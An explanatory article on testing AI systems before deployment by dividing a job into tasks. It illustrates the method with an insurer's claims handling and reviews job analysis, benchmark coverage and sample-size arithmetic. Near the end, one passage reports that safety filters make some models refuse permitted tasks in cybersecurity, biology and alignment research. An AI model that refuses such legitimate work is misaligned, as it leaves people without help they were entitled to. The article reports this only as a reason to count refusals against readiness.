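# Evaluating AI systems before deployment by dividing the work into tasks

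## What it means to test an AI system task by task

Task-by-task evaluation is a way to judge whether an AI system is ready for a particular piece of work before anyone relies on it. Evaluators divide the work into tasks, test the system on each one, and combine the results into an overall judgment. The dividing step, called decomposition, is much older than AI testing. Personnel psychologists and labour economists were splitting jobs into tasks decades ago, and evaluators have adopted their tools and face some of the same difficulties.

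Suppose that an insurer is considering an AI system for handling claims on home insurance. At present a claims handler's work on a file consists of up to six tasks:

1. checking documents (is the form complete, and are the receipts and photographs there?)
2. confirming cover (does the policy cover this loss, on this date?)
3. assessing evidence (does the material support the claimant's account?)
4. setting the amount
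5. writing to the claimant
6. referring suspicious claims to an investigator

A task here is a piece of work with a recognisable start, a result and a standard of success. For an insurer, confirming cover starts when the file is complete, ends in a yes or no with the policy clause that supports it, and succeeds if a senior handler reading the same policy would agree. In *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, David Autor (2013) defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output" and distinguishes it from a skill, which is a capability that a worker brings to tasks. The distinction matters in testing because an insurer that finds a system good at reading comprehension, which is something like a skill, still does not know whether the system confirms cover correctly.

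A job consists of one worker's tasks and the responsibility for how they fit together. A handler who notices, halfway through the letter, that the pipe burst the day before the policy began will go back and reconsider whether the claim is covered, even though returning to an earlier decision isn't one of the six listed tasks.

The deployment context is the setting in which the insurer will use the system: the kinds of claim, the staff and customers, the policy database and payments software, the sum the system may pay without a signature, and the consequences of a wrong refusal or a wrong payment. A test item is one instance of a task. An item for confirming cover might consist of a policy, a claim form and an instruction to decide whether the policy covers the claim, with the correct answer on record for grading. A task score is the system's measured success on all the items for one task.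 At the end, the insurer wants a readiness judgement, which is a decision to let the system do stated work under stated conditions. It might let the system check documents and draft letters on small claims, provided a handler reads every refusal before it goes out.

### The model and the system around it

The insurer would be deploying a system, but many published test results describe models. The model is the trained component, usually a large language model. The system is the product that developers build around it. For claims, the system would include a search tool over the policy documents, filters on inputs and outputs, a link to the payments software, and perhaps permission to carry out several steps without asking.

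*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI), illustrates how the same weakness can cause different failures once a model is part of a product. A general-purpose model that makes things up may invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy. An agent, a system that can act through software tools, may process the wrong refund or report an action it never took. A high rank on a public leaderboard therefore does not show that a system is fit to deploy. Singapore AISI warns that a model may still fail once developers combine it with domain data, filters, search and long conversations.

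*AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a related distinction between evaluating only a model's outputs and evaluating its effects on real-world outcomes, such as users' decisions.

Testers who work with real products seem to have reached the same view. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot matched 17 organisations deploying generative AI with 16 testing firms, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. Participants rarely used off-the-shelf benchmark data, except to test content safety in public-facing applications. They most often used test sets made for the particular use, according to the pilot's main report, AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025). These findings are evidence of what testers found usable, but they do not show that the tests predicted how the products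 behaved after launch.

To test the system, evaluators should also access it the way its users will, with the same tools, filters and memory of earlier exchanges, but keep it isolated from live services. The insurer would run its test claims through the complete product, connected to an accurate copy of the payments software, so that a wrong payment shows up in the record but no money leaves the bank.

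### From job analysis to the task approach

In personnel psychology, job analysis is the practice of studying what a worker does in order to describe the job, so that employers can recruit and train for it. The US Labor Department did this on a national scale, and in 1939 it published the first Dictionary of Occupational Titles to help public employment offices place job seekers. By the fourth edition, in 1977, the department's examiners were visiting workplaces with a manual called the Handbook for Analyzing Jobs and rating more than 12,000 occupations on 44 scales, including training time, physical demands and aptitudes.

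Economists later used those ratings, which the examiners had made for other purposes, to study how computers change work. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) took what they called a "machine's-eye" view of work. They treated it as a series of tasks, such as moving an object, performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy, and asked which of them a computer could perform. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. They argued that computers replace workers in routine tasks and make workers more productive in nonroutine problem-solving and communication.

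To test this, they matched the Dictionary's ratings to employment data from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s on, routine work declined and nonroutine analytic and interactive work grew, with the shift concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. Their model could account for 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations, which an analyst who tracked only job titles would have missed.

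The line Autor and colleagues drew between routine and nonroutine tasks no longer holds. Their examples of nonroutine tasks include driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on personal cheques, and machines now do both. But the practice of asking about tasks instead of occupations has lasted.

The data behind that practice have known faults. In 1998 the Labor Department replaced the Dictionary with O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 occupations by their tasks and skills. Autor was "only moderately comfortable" with either source. Rating an occupation treats everyone in it as doing the same work, and the rating becomes outdated as the work changes. The insurer would have both problems if it took its task list from a national database, since two of its own handlers may divide their time quite differently.

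### Why the unit matters: 47% and 9%

Two conflicting forecasts from the 2010s show how much the choice of unit of analysis can change a result. Both concern the machine learning and robotics of their day, so neither is a guide to what AI can do in 2026.

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. They assessed whole occupations. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the O\*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled an occupation automatable only if they considered all of its tasks automatable. They then trained a classifier to predict these labels from nine O\*NET variables for abilities and conditions they expected to hinder automation, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation. The classifier gave each of 702 occupations a probability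 of computerisation, and the 47% is the share of workers in occupations with a probability above 0.7.

Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators were in the hand-labelled group, with a label of 1 and a final probability of 0.98. Counted this way, either all claims handlers in the country were at high risk or none were.

In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) applied Frey and Osborne's probabilities to individual workers' jobs. They used an international survey in which workers reported what they did at work. They matched the probabilities to the American respondents, estimated how they varied with people's tasks (and with things like education and firm size), and used the result to predict a probability for each person. The share of workers with a probability of 70% or more was 9% in the US and averaged 9% across 21 OECD countries.

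Bookkeeping clerks and retail salespeople help explain the gap. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, yet only 24% of those clerks did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, the probability was 92% and the share was 4%.

The change of unit does not seem to explain the whole difference between 47% and 9%. *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017), a later paper by the same three economists, found that allowing for the variety of tasks within occupations lowers the US figure from 38% to 9%, other things equal. Something else in the data or method must explain the drop from 47% to 38%. Regression predictions also tend to be closer to the middle than the figures used to fit them, so a 70% cut-off may by itself remove some workers from the count. Neither study tested a machine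 on a task, and the 9% rests on the same expert labels as the 47%.

The same effect appears on a smaller scale when firms assess AI agents today. In *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management*, Li and Ye (2026) rated 127 tasks in financial-services IT on four levels, from work that an agent can do alone to work that people must still do. One activity, software architecture design, broke into seven tasks that spanned all four levels. Compiling the document was at the easy end and making the architectural decisions was at the hard end, so a single middling score for the activity would have been wrong about both. In a pilot, agents completed about 95% of the easiest tasks unaided, about 70% at the next level and about 40% at the one after. That pattern is encouraging for task-level ratings, although Li and Ye treat their direct comparison with activity-level ratings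 as only suggestive.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, object that task-level studies assume automation removes tasks one at a time while a person keeps coordinating the rest. They argue that an agent that receives a goal, plans the steps and delivers a finished product takes over the coordination as well. Their figures come from projected adoption curves and keyword rules applied to O\*NET text, which is weak evidence that agents do this across whole occupations. But the objection still applies to testing, because if the insurer hands the whole file to an agent, the agent also decides what to do next, and the insurer has to test those decisions too.

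### The argument behind the method

An evaluator who moves from task scores to a readiness judgement is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. The list is complete. It contains every task that matters in the deployment context.
2. The test items stand for the tasks. Success on the items is success at the task, across the range of cases that will arise.
3. The scores hold in use. The system will do as well at work as it did under test.
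4. The scores combine. Some rule turns the separate task scores into a sound verdict on the whole.

The conclusion is that the evaluation shows whether the system is ready for the work.

Evaluators seldom write the argument out, but official guidance contains most of it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK, the EU and Japan. It advises evaluators to settle the purpose of a test before choosing one, to consider coverage "across the space of relevant tasks", and to measure the components of a capability separately. Two of its terms, construct validity (whether a test measures what it purports to measure) and external validity (whether results under test conditions carry over to real ones), correspond to premises in the list.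 Singapore AISI similarly asks for test data that represent the system's purpose, cover the relevant topics and failures, and reflect how people really use it. For a system that writes medical notes, that means summaries of consultations rather than multiple-choice questions.

There is less guidance on how to combine scores. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science puts the interpretation of results outside the scope of its document, so evaluators have to find a rule themselves and defend it.

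Any of the premises can fail while the others hold. The insurer's list might leave out answering claimants who dispute a refusal, and adding test letters on other subjects would not show how the system treats them. The list might be complete, but the test items for assessing evidence might all contain clean scans, when real claimants send photographs of crumpled receipts. A fair sample of last year's files can still mislead if the testers used an up-to-date policy database and the live one is three weeks out of date. Every task score might be accurate and their average still overstate how ready the system is, because excellent letters raise the average even when the refusals they explain are wrong.

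In practice, none of the premises is strictly true. Every list of tasks omits something, and the system is always used in conditions a little different from those it was tested in. An evaluator has to ask how far each premise is from being true in the particular case, and what could go wrong as a result.

### What task scores add to a general benchmark

Scoring each task separately shows the insurer which part of a claim the finished system gets wrong. A model's 90% score on graduate-level science questions doesn't show this, although a general benchmark costs less to run and may be enough for an early choice among models. Singapore AISI recommends breaking results down by type of case or capability and then reading the system's logs to find the cause of a failure. Evaluators can also test components separately. If private data leak, such tests can show whether the leak happens when the system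 calls a tool or when it writes its answer, which are faults that need different repairs. In the same way, an insurer whose system sets wrong amounts could check whether the system misreads the invoice or the policy limit.

Evaluators can also tailor the tests to one use. AI Verify Foundation points out that tolerance for error is lower in a clinical application than in a customer-service chatbot, and it varies just as much within a single job. The insurer can demand more accuracy on questions of cover than on the wording of letters, and it can deploy the system for document checks while handlers keep the referrals. However, results from one deployment are hard to compare with results from another, which Singapore AISI counts among the field's open problems. A second insurer with different policies and customers could not assume that the first one's scores applied to its own work. Good test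 data also take more work to create than they appear to.

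## How a job is divided into tasks

The six tasks on the insurer's list came from a rough description of what a claims handler does. Before building tests, the insurer needs to know whether the list is complete and whether its tasks are the right size. It could check the list against an occupational database, analyse the work with its own handlers, or extract tasks from job adverts and software logs. Each source misses a different part of the work.

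### Occupational databases

O\*NET is the easiest starting point because the US Labor Department has already listed the tasks. Dorsey and Oppler, in a chapter for the OECD on comparing AI with human workers, count over 20,000 occupation-specific tasks in it. O\*NET also describes work more broadly, in about 2,000 detailed activities, 300 intermediate ones and a few dozen general ones. A specific description captures one job more accurately, but findings based on it are hard to apply to other jobs. In Dorsey and Oppler's experience, the right level of detail depends heavily on the decision that the information will serve.

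Autor's worry that such databases treat everyone in an occupation alike seems well founded. O\*NET lists 13 tasks for economists, whereas Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, found 24,048 in 2,818 UK Civil Service adverts for economists, though many are no doubt similar. They also had eight language models estimate how much of each task current AI could perform, using tasks from across the wider Civil Service. About 65% of the variation in those estimates was between tasks within the same role, while profession and grade together accounted for only 4%. Some of the variation may reflect how managers word adverts rather than what people do. Even so, a task list for the average claims handler seems a poor guide to the work of any particular claims team.

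### Hierarchical task analysis

Human-factors engineers, who study how people work with machines, have a more thorough method called hierarchical task analysis. They developed it in the 1960s, at first to train operators in steel and petrochemical plants. So much of that work was mental that timing people's movements no longer described it well. Annett, one of the developers, warns in *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (2003) against listing actions without knowing their purpose, since people may reach the same goal by different routes.

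The analyst starts with the goal of the whole task, breaks it into subgoals, then breaks those down further. For each operation, the analyst records the goal, the input that triggers it, the action, and the feedback that shows the goal has been met. The operations under a goal should cover all of it without overlapping.

The analyst also writes a plan for each group of operations, specifying when to do each one. A plan can be a fixed sequence, a choice that depends on circumstances, or an instruction to pursue two goals at once. In one of Annett's examples, a supermarket cashier's work is divided into five operations. Under the plan, the cashier sets up the till at the start of the shift, deals with purchases when a customer arrives, and closes the till at the end of the shift. The cashier cleans the conveyor only after a spillage and calls a supervisor only when a problem is too hard to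 handle alone.

The insurer's list leaves out returning to an earlier decision. Adding plans would fix this, because a plan could include the rule "if anything changes the date of the loss, return to confirming cover", and the insurer could then write test items for that rule.

An analyst could keep dividing operations indefinitely, so the method has a stop rule. In Annett's general version, the analyst stops when the probability of failure multiplied by the cost of failure is acceptably low. Suppose the insurer expects a clumsy sentence in 5% of letters, at a cost of £2 each in follow-up calls, and a wrong decision in 2% of cover checks, at a cost of £3,000 each. The expected cost is 10p per letter and £60 per cover check. The insurer can leave letter-writing as a single operation but should divide the cover check further, perhaps into finding the right version of the policy, establishing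 the date of loss and applying the exclusions.

The stop rule needs care when an AI system does the task. Annett points out that performance depends on the operator as well as the task, so an analysis for complete novices may need much more detail than one for experts. Unlike a human novice, an AI system may fail at steps that no handler ever gets wrong, such as noticing that two photographs show different kitchens. An analyst who estimates failure rates from human experience would stop dividing the task too early to find these failures.

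### Interviews and observation

Annett suggests that interviews with experts are often the best way to begin gathering information for such an analysis, especially if they concentrate on goals and failures. Observation can confirm what the experts report, but an observer may see few of the uncommon events that matter most. For *Human reliability analysis of bronchoscope-assisted percutaneous dilatational tracheostomy*, researchers watched seven doctors insert breathing tubes in four patients. That is enough to learn the usual steps, but probably not enough to learn what doctors do when something rare goes wrong.

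Simulating emergencies can show which tasks they involve, though the resulting list will still omit tasks from emergencies nobody thought to stage. In *Modeling nursing care tasks in simulated emergency scenarios*, researchers filmed nurses responding to staged stroke and Covid-19 emergencies, then recorded every action and when it happened. An insurer could do the same with a staged fraudulent claim.

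Interviews and film do not reliably capture tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to describe it. Annett recalls a case in which even skilled operators were unclear about the cues behind an important decision. It took an experiment that blocked certain sources of information to show that they were unconsciously relying on the sound of the machinery, not the sight of the product. A tester who assumed they relied on sight would have given an AI system pictures of the product but no sound.

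### Job adverts, and the hours inferred from them

Ledingham and colleagues used 283,484 existing job adverts, each describing a particular post. They told a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to extract the tasks from each advert in the order they appeared. This produced 2.7 million tasks, with a median of eight per advert.

Job adverts are also written to attract applicants. Ledingham and colleagues acknowledge that managers may describe the most engaging parts of a job, reuse an old description or have AI draft a new one. In the researchers' experience, Civil Service adverts tend to leave out routine administration, which AI is more likely to be able to do. More is lost when the model extracts tasks from the adverts, because it was told to ignore vague outcomes and accountability and to keep only what the postholder does on a typical day. This excludes phrases like "deliver on strategic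 priorities", but it also excludes the responsibility for making the tasks fit together.

Adverts rarely give the time each task takes, so Ledingham and colleagues inferred it from the order. They assumed that each task takes three-quarters as long as the one before it, and that the total is a 37-hour week. For an advert with *n* tasks, the hours for task *j* are:

37 × 0.75^(*j*−1) ÷ (1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … + 0.75^(*n*−1))

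Their worked example is a human-resources post in a central government department. The 0.75 column below contains their figures, and the columns on either side use the same formula with other rates.

| Task, in advert order | Hours if all equal | Hours at 0.75 | Hours at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reporting and insight on HR issues | 6.17 | 11.25 | 18.79 |
| Engaging with stakeholders | 6.17 | 8.44 | 9.40 |
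| Coordinating with customers | 6.17 | 6.33 | 4.70 |
| Communicating with senior leaders | 6.17 | 4.75 | 2.35 |
| Gathering requirements for automated solutions | 6.17 | 3.56 | 1.17 |
| Designing and building automated solutions | 6.17 | 2.67 | 0.59 |

The hours depend almost entirely on the assumed rate. For example, reporting takes a sixth of the week in one column and half in another. Ledingham and colleagues chose a rate of 0.75 after talking to hiring managers. They had no records of how people spent their time and never formally tested the figure.

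The main results hardly depend on how hours are divided among tasks. The estimated share of this job that AI could perform is 0.433 with equal hours, 0.444 at a rate of 0.75 and 0.493 at 0.5. The results for the whole workforce are similarly stable, but the hours assigned to any one task may still be wrong.

The inference has a second weakness, which changing the rate doesn't reveal, because its estimates depend on how the work is divided into tasks. The first task in the table could just as fairly be split into two, "regular reporting" and "insight on HR issues". The advert would then have seven tasks, and the formula would give these two 10.7 and 8.0 hours a week, a total of 18.7 hours for work that was given 11.25 hours as a single task. An insurer that wants to know how its handlers spend their time would do better to have them keep a diary for two weeks.

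### Usage logs

Logs of AI use record what people ask AI to do, including tasks that wouldn't appear in a job advert. Anthropic publishes an index that matches conversations with its Claude models to O\*NET tasks. The UK version that Ledingham and colleagues used contained 680 of O\*NET's roughly 20,000 tasks. A task may be missing because AI can't do it, because nobody has tried, or because it happens away from a computer, and nobody can tell which from the log. Matching requests to O\*NET's descriptions also forces new kinds of work into old categories.

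Ordinary workplace records have a similar limitation. Annett notes that logs and flight recorders are usually designed for engineering purposes, which makes the human contribution hard to pick out. The insurer's payments software will show when a handler approved a claim but not the phone call that settled the handler's doubts.

### How finely to divide the work

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, explains its rule for deciding how small a task should be. Epoch AI wanted to track how close AI is to doing AI research. The nearest occupation in O\*NET, computer and information research scientists, has 15 tasks. The first, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers almost everything an AI engineer does.

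The paper uses its own list instead, with over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The "Run" category, for example, covers carrying out training runs and serving models to the public. Its three subcategories are monitoring runs, keeping the hardware working, and keeping the public service reliable. The tasks are as specific as catching problems in a training run while it is under way.

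They split a task whenever its parts would plausibly be automated at very different times. They split more finely where the work depends on "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how AI will do there. They also considered arranging the list by stage of model development, but then tasks such as writing code for experiments would have appeared several times.

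They then rated each task for how far current AI automates it:

| Rating | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example with lookups or polishing text | Works as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives the work and reviews all of it |
| 3 | Does large pieces under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
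| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Completes the task from start to finish | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt. It made the list from a literature review and brainstorming, and it expects to have described some tasks wrongly and missed others. A "4" is therefore an informed opinion and doesn't mean that anyone has tested a system on the task.

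The splitting rule is more useful than the ratings because it also works for tests. Ledingham and colleagues had eight models rate how much of "photocopying and scanning documents" AI could do, and the answers ranged from none to all of it. The explanations for the lowest ratings cited the physical handling of paper and equipment, while others treated it as a task software could largely do. Splitting the task into feeding paper into the scanner and naming and filing the scans would probably have removed most of the disagreement. Li and Ye's software architecture activity also needed splitting. On the insurer's list, assessing evidence combines reading the total on an invoice with judging whether a stain came from a burst pipe, and a single score for both would be hard to act on.

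To apply the rule, the insurer has to guess what will be hard for AI before anyone has tested it. It can correct a bad guess later. If a first round of testing shows that failures cluster in one kind of case, that kind should probably be its own task. The insurer should also keep Annett's stop rule, because two steps that are equally easy for a system may differ greatly in how serious an error would be. But each split requires more testing. With 50 test items per task, six tasks need 300 items and 24 tasks need 1,200.

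*MedHELM* (2025), a set of medical benchmarks for language models, includes a list of tasks for the whole field of medicine. It criticises some earlier lists for grouping datasets without asking clinicians, and others for putting quite different skills under the single label "generation". Its own list follows the way clinicians think about their daily work and has three levels. For example, "clinical decision support" is a category, "supporting diagnostic decisions" is a subcategory within it, and generating a list of possible diagnoses is a task. This arrangement ties every benchmark to something clinicians do, but it does not guarantee that every task has a benchmark. Tasks listed in O\*NET may also lack benchmarks.

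*MedHELM* defines a task as a discrete action in the delivery of care, which makes tasks easier to test. This definition fits less well with continuous work, such as monitoring one patient while treating another. Hierarchical task analysis can record such work in a plan with two simultaneous goals.

### Objections to task lists

Critics can object that the most important work is often the least likely to be written down. The human-resources job studied by Ledingham and colleagues is an example. In a redesign exercise, a language model assigned the job's routine reporting to AI and proposed human work to fill the freed time. The proposed work included checking AI-written reports for plausible but wrong conclusions, such as a jump in resignations that is really a data-loading error. It also included explaining anomalies whose causes aren't in the data, such as a departmental reorganisation.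 An officer who compiled the reports by hand presumably did both already. The job advert covered all of this with the phrase "regular reporting and insight", so a tester working from the advert could easily have tested only the compiling.

Good analysts have ways to find work that a task list leaves out. Annett recommends asking what might happen as well as what should, estimating the consequences of each failure, and taking the draft back to the people who do the job. On a second look, those people often realise that events don't always follow the standard course, or that something that has never happened could. These methods reduce omissions, but nobody can show that none remain. An analyst can therefore answer Gupta and Kumar's worry about coordination where the rule for moving between tasks can be written down, but less fully where an experienced handler senses that a file needs another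 look.

Task lists also go out of date. Epoch AI describes AI research as fast-changing and expects to re-rate its list as AI improves, while new ministers can change a civil servant's responsibilities overnight. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) scored all 19,265 O\*NET task statements for how far each involves producing a first version of something, as opposed to judging whether it is right. Scores based on the 2026 release of O\*NET correlated at 0.996 with those based on an earlier one. The work may have barely changed, or the descriptions may not have kept up with it, and the correlation doesn't show which. The insurer should date its list and revise it when it launches a product or changes its software.

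Another problem is that two analysts may divide the same job differently. In 200 job adverts that Ledingham and colleagues checked by hand, the language model found an average of 12 tasks per advert and a human reviewer found eight. Sometimes the difference is harmless. In an advert for a senior project manager, the model listed project governance and working with stakeholders separately, while the reviewer kept them together. But the reviewer also omitted a real part of the job, leading the project team day to day.

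Annett concedes that there is little direct evidence on how far trained analysts agree. In one experiment Annett describes, students learned the main features of hierarchical task analysis and then analysed painting a door or making a cup of tea. They did poorly, particularly at building the hierarchy. After more training they did better, but still imperfectly. A survey of 30 task analyses in the defence industry found that only half specified a rule for when to stop dividing the task.

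Medical researchers often decide by consensus how finely to divide a job. For *The application of human reliability analysis to carpal tunnel decompression*, five surgeons decided together how much detail to include, for instance whether "complete the safety checklist" was one step or several. For *Neonatal nasogastric tube feeding in a low-resource African setting*, three researchers aimed for three to ten subgoals under each goal and stopped when they agreed that the steps were detailed enough. Consensus produces a usable list, but it doesn't show how much the experts' lists would have differed if each had worked alone.

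The evidence is better on how well people agree when they rate tasks on an existing list. Fifteen specialists in AI tools for the Civil Service rated 71 tasks for Ledingham and colleagues. Agreement among the specialists was low, at 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Gan's four human coders also disagreed substantially about individual tasks. Yet when Ledingham and colleagues repeatedly split their specialists at random into groups of eight and seven, the groups' average ratings correlated at 0.89. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual ratings. Two task lists can't be averaged this way, but an insurer can have two analysts list the tasks separately and then look closely at every task that only one of them found.

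The last objection is that an AI system may not need to do everything a person does. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise the key takeaways, which AI systems might not need to do if they can share information in other ways. Epoch AI also accepts that AI may come to do research so differently from people that a list of human tasks would not cover what it does. An insurer that tested every human step might reject a system for failing at a step it doesn't need.

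The best reply is to list goals instead of methods. Annett notes that designers sometimes stop an analysis once they have described what must be achieved, without specifying how. The insurer can replace "write a file note" with "make sure the next person can see why the claim was refused", and test whether the system achieves that, whatever method it uses.

AI also creates tasks that won't appear on a list of the work people do now. Ledingham and colleagues had a language model redesign 10,000 civil service roles, and 66% of the replacement tasks it proposed explicitly involved reviewing or checking AI output. No department has made these changes, but the insurer already plans to have a handler read every refusal before it goes out. That check belongs on the list, with test items to measure whether handlers catch the system's mistakes.

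## Which tasks are tested and what can be inferred about the rest

Coverage is the share of the tasks in a deployment context that have enough test items. Suppose the insurer has enough items for checking documents, deciding cover, calculating amounts and writing letters, but none for assessing evidence or referring suspicious claims. It has covered four of the six tasks, or 67%. If handlers spend 45% of their hours on the two missing tasks, coverage by time is only 55%. Coverage by the cost of mistakes could be lower still, since a missed fraud costs more than a clumsy letter. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states whether it is measured by tasks, time or cost, and how many items are enough.

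### How much work existing benchmarks cover

The insurer may not find existing tests for many of its tasks. Mercor, a company that sells data to AI developers, compared 29 benchmarks with O\*NET in *A benchmark map of the US economy* (2026). It counted 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%, as covered. Only 208 of 923 occupations had at least one task with five or more prompts, where a prompt is the request in one test item. These included 29 of the 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations.

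Mercor had a language model tag each prompt with every O\*NET task that seemed to match it, and counted a task as covered if at least five prompts had its tag. Mercor compared the model's tags with those of human experts, but only on benchmarks that Mercor had made.

The method follows *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to match 43 benchmarks to O\*NET categories. Two people checked a sample of 90 examples, and agreement was about 90%. That is reassuring about the general approach, though Mercor's matching was harder because its model had to choose from thousands of narrow tasks.

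Even a correct tag may show only that a prompt and a task concern the same kind of work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, found that three prominent work benchmarks all give the system a single fixed prompt and grade a single set of outputs. One O\*NET task for lawyers is advising clients about lawsuits and their legal rights, and a prompt like that could receive this tag even though the system has no client to question or reassure.

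Wang and colleagues report coverage of 56.5% of work domains and 85.4% of skills, much higher than Mercor's. Most of the difference probably comes from how coverage is counted. Their percentages appear to be shares of 23 job families and 41 broad activities, and a single example is enough to count a category as covered. An insurer could inflate its own coverage figure in the same way by merging six tasks into "handling claims" and writing one test item.

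Mercor's figure is probably too low for the economy as a whole. Mercor left out benchmarks that leading models had nearly mastered, limited the number from each job family, and acknowledges that any incomplete list will understate coverage. O\*NET also includes much physical work that no computer-based benchmark could test. Wang and colleagues counted 5,806 O\*NET tasks that involve computer use, and 924 would be about 16% of those. Mercor also estimates that 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage, but that estimate relies on a language model's guesses about how workers divide their time.

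Mercor also has a commercial interest in the result, because its *Off-the-shelf data* catalogue offers AI labs more than 50,000 tasks to license, and a map showing many gaps helps advertise them. But Wang and colleagues, who are academics, found the same skew. Computing and mathematics dominate the benchmarks they studied but provide only 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples, although they classed 88% of its work as digital.

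### Three rules for choosing tasks

Benchmark makers have to choose which tasks to test, and how they choose limits what can be inferred from a score. They often choose by economic weight. OpenAI's GDPval, for example, draws on occupations with large wage totals in large industries. A high score on such a benchmark supports claims about work that employers spend a lot on, but gives much less support to claims about smaller occupations. Mercor found that, among tasks AI could plausibly do, benchmarks heavily cover those of lawyers but hardly any of those of legal secretaries or court clerks. Wage totals also don't measure the cost of mistakes, which matters more to an insurer than the size of its payroll.

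A second rule is to test what workers want to hand over. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) began with a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they would like AI to take over each duty in their occupation. It kept occupations that averaged above 3 on a five-point scale, ranked them by total wages, and dropped duties that could not be turned into digital, gradable work. Because of the wage ranking, economic weight still influenced the choice. The result was 130 tasks in 35 occupations. Reporters, for instance, wanted help with checking facts against source material, so one task requires the system to reconcile several years of water-quality data before writing anything.

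Each JobBench task has about 36 yes-or-no criteria, arranged in chains that follow the reasoning an expert would use. A chain earns its points only if the system meets every criterion in it, and the task score is the points earned divided by the points available. In an insurer's version, one chain might require the right policy version, date of loss, exclusion and payment. A system that reached the right payment from the wrong policy would get no points for that chain. This guards against lucky answers, but because partly correct chains earn nothing, a score of 46% doesn't mean the system did 46% of the work correctly.

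The best of 36 combinations of model and agent software, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, scored 45.9% on the harder half of JobBench's tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since. Li and colleagues kept a task only if trial runs by several agents had together met nearly all of its criteria, which excluded work that was completely beyond those agents. JobBench can therefore be used to compare systems on chores that workers would like to give up, but not to measure how much of that work AI is unable to do. Employers may also want to automate quite different tasks from the ones their staff would give up.

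The third rule is to test where advanced AI is likely to be most valuable. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, did this with a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors where expensive models pay for themselves, so a benchmark based on each sector's share of the economy would measure the wrong things. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance.

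The best model scored 12% when GDPx launched at the start of November 2026. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports that by 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4%. These scores are useful for following progress at the frontier. SemiAnalysis wanted very difficult tasks that would leave room for future models to improve, so the scores don't mean that AI fails at four-fifths of legal or biological work.

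Some of the missing points are also due to safety filters, which make certain models refuse tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended). Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking without those fields and consider either one defensible. Leaving refusals out seems fair when comparing ability, but they should count when judging readiness, since a biologist whose request the system refuses still has to do the work.

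None of the three rules would select the insurer's tasks. The insurer should probably start with the tasks it plans to hand over to the AI system, and write the most test items for those where mistakes would be frequent or expensive.

### What a few test items can show

Even a task that is tested may have too few items to support a conclusion. If a system succeeds on four items out of five, its score is 80%, but the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from roughly 28% to 99%. A system with a true rate of 28% would get four or more right in about one test in 40, and a system at the top of the interval would get four or fewer right equally rarely. Any true rate between those limits is reasonably compatible with the result.

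| Result | Score | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 28% to 99% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 66% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

Mercor's threshold of five prompts is enough to show that someone has begun testing a task, but not how well a system does it.

A perfect score also leaves room for error. If a system fails at a rate *p*, its chance of getting through *n* independent items without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

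*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and it is accurate once *n* reaches a few dozen. With 50 items and no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 6%. For the cover check, where the insurer estimates that a wrong decision costs £3,000, a 6% failure rate would cost an average of £180 per claim, three times the £60 it expected. To rule out a failure rate above 2%, the insurer would need to test about 150 items with no failures.

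The same arithmetic applies to a system that fails every test task. At launch, nearly every model scored zero on the finance and law tasks in GDPx. The benchmark averages about 19 tasks per field, and a system that fails all 19 could still succeed on about 15% of tasks of the same kind.

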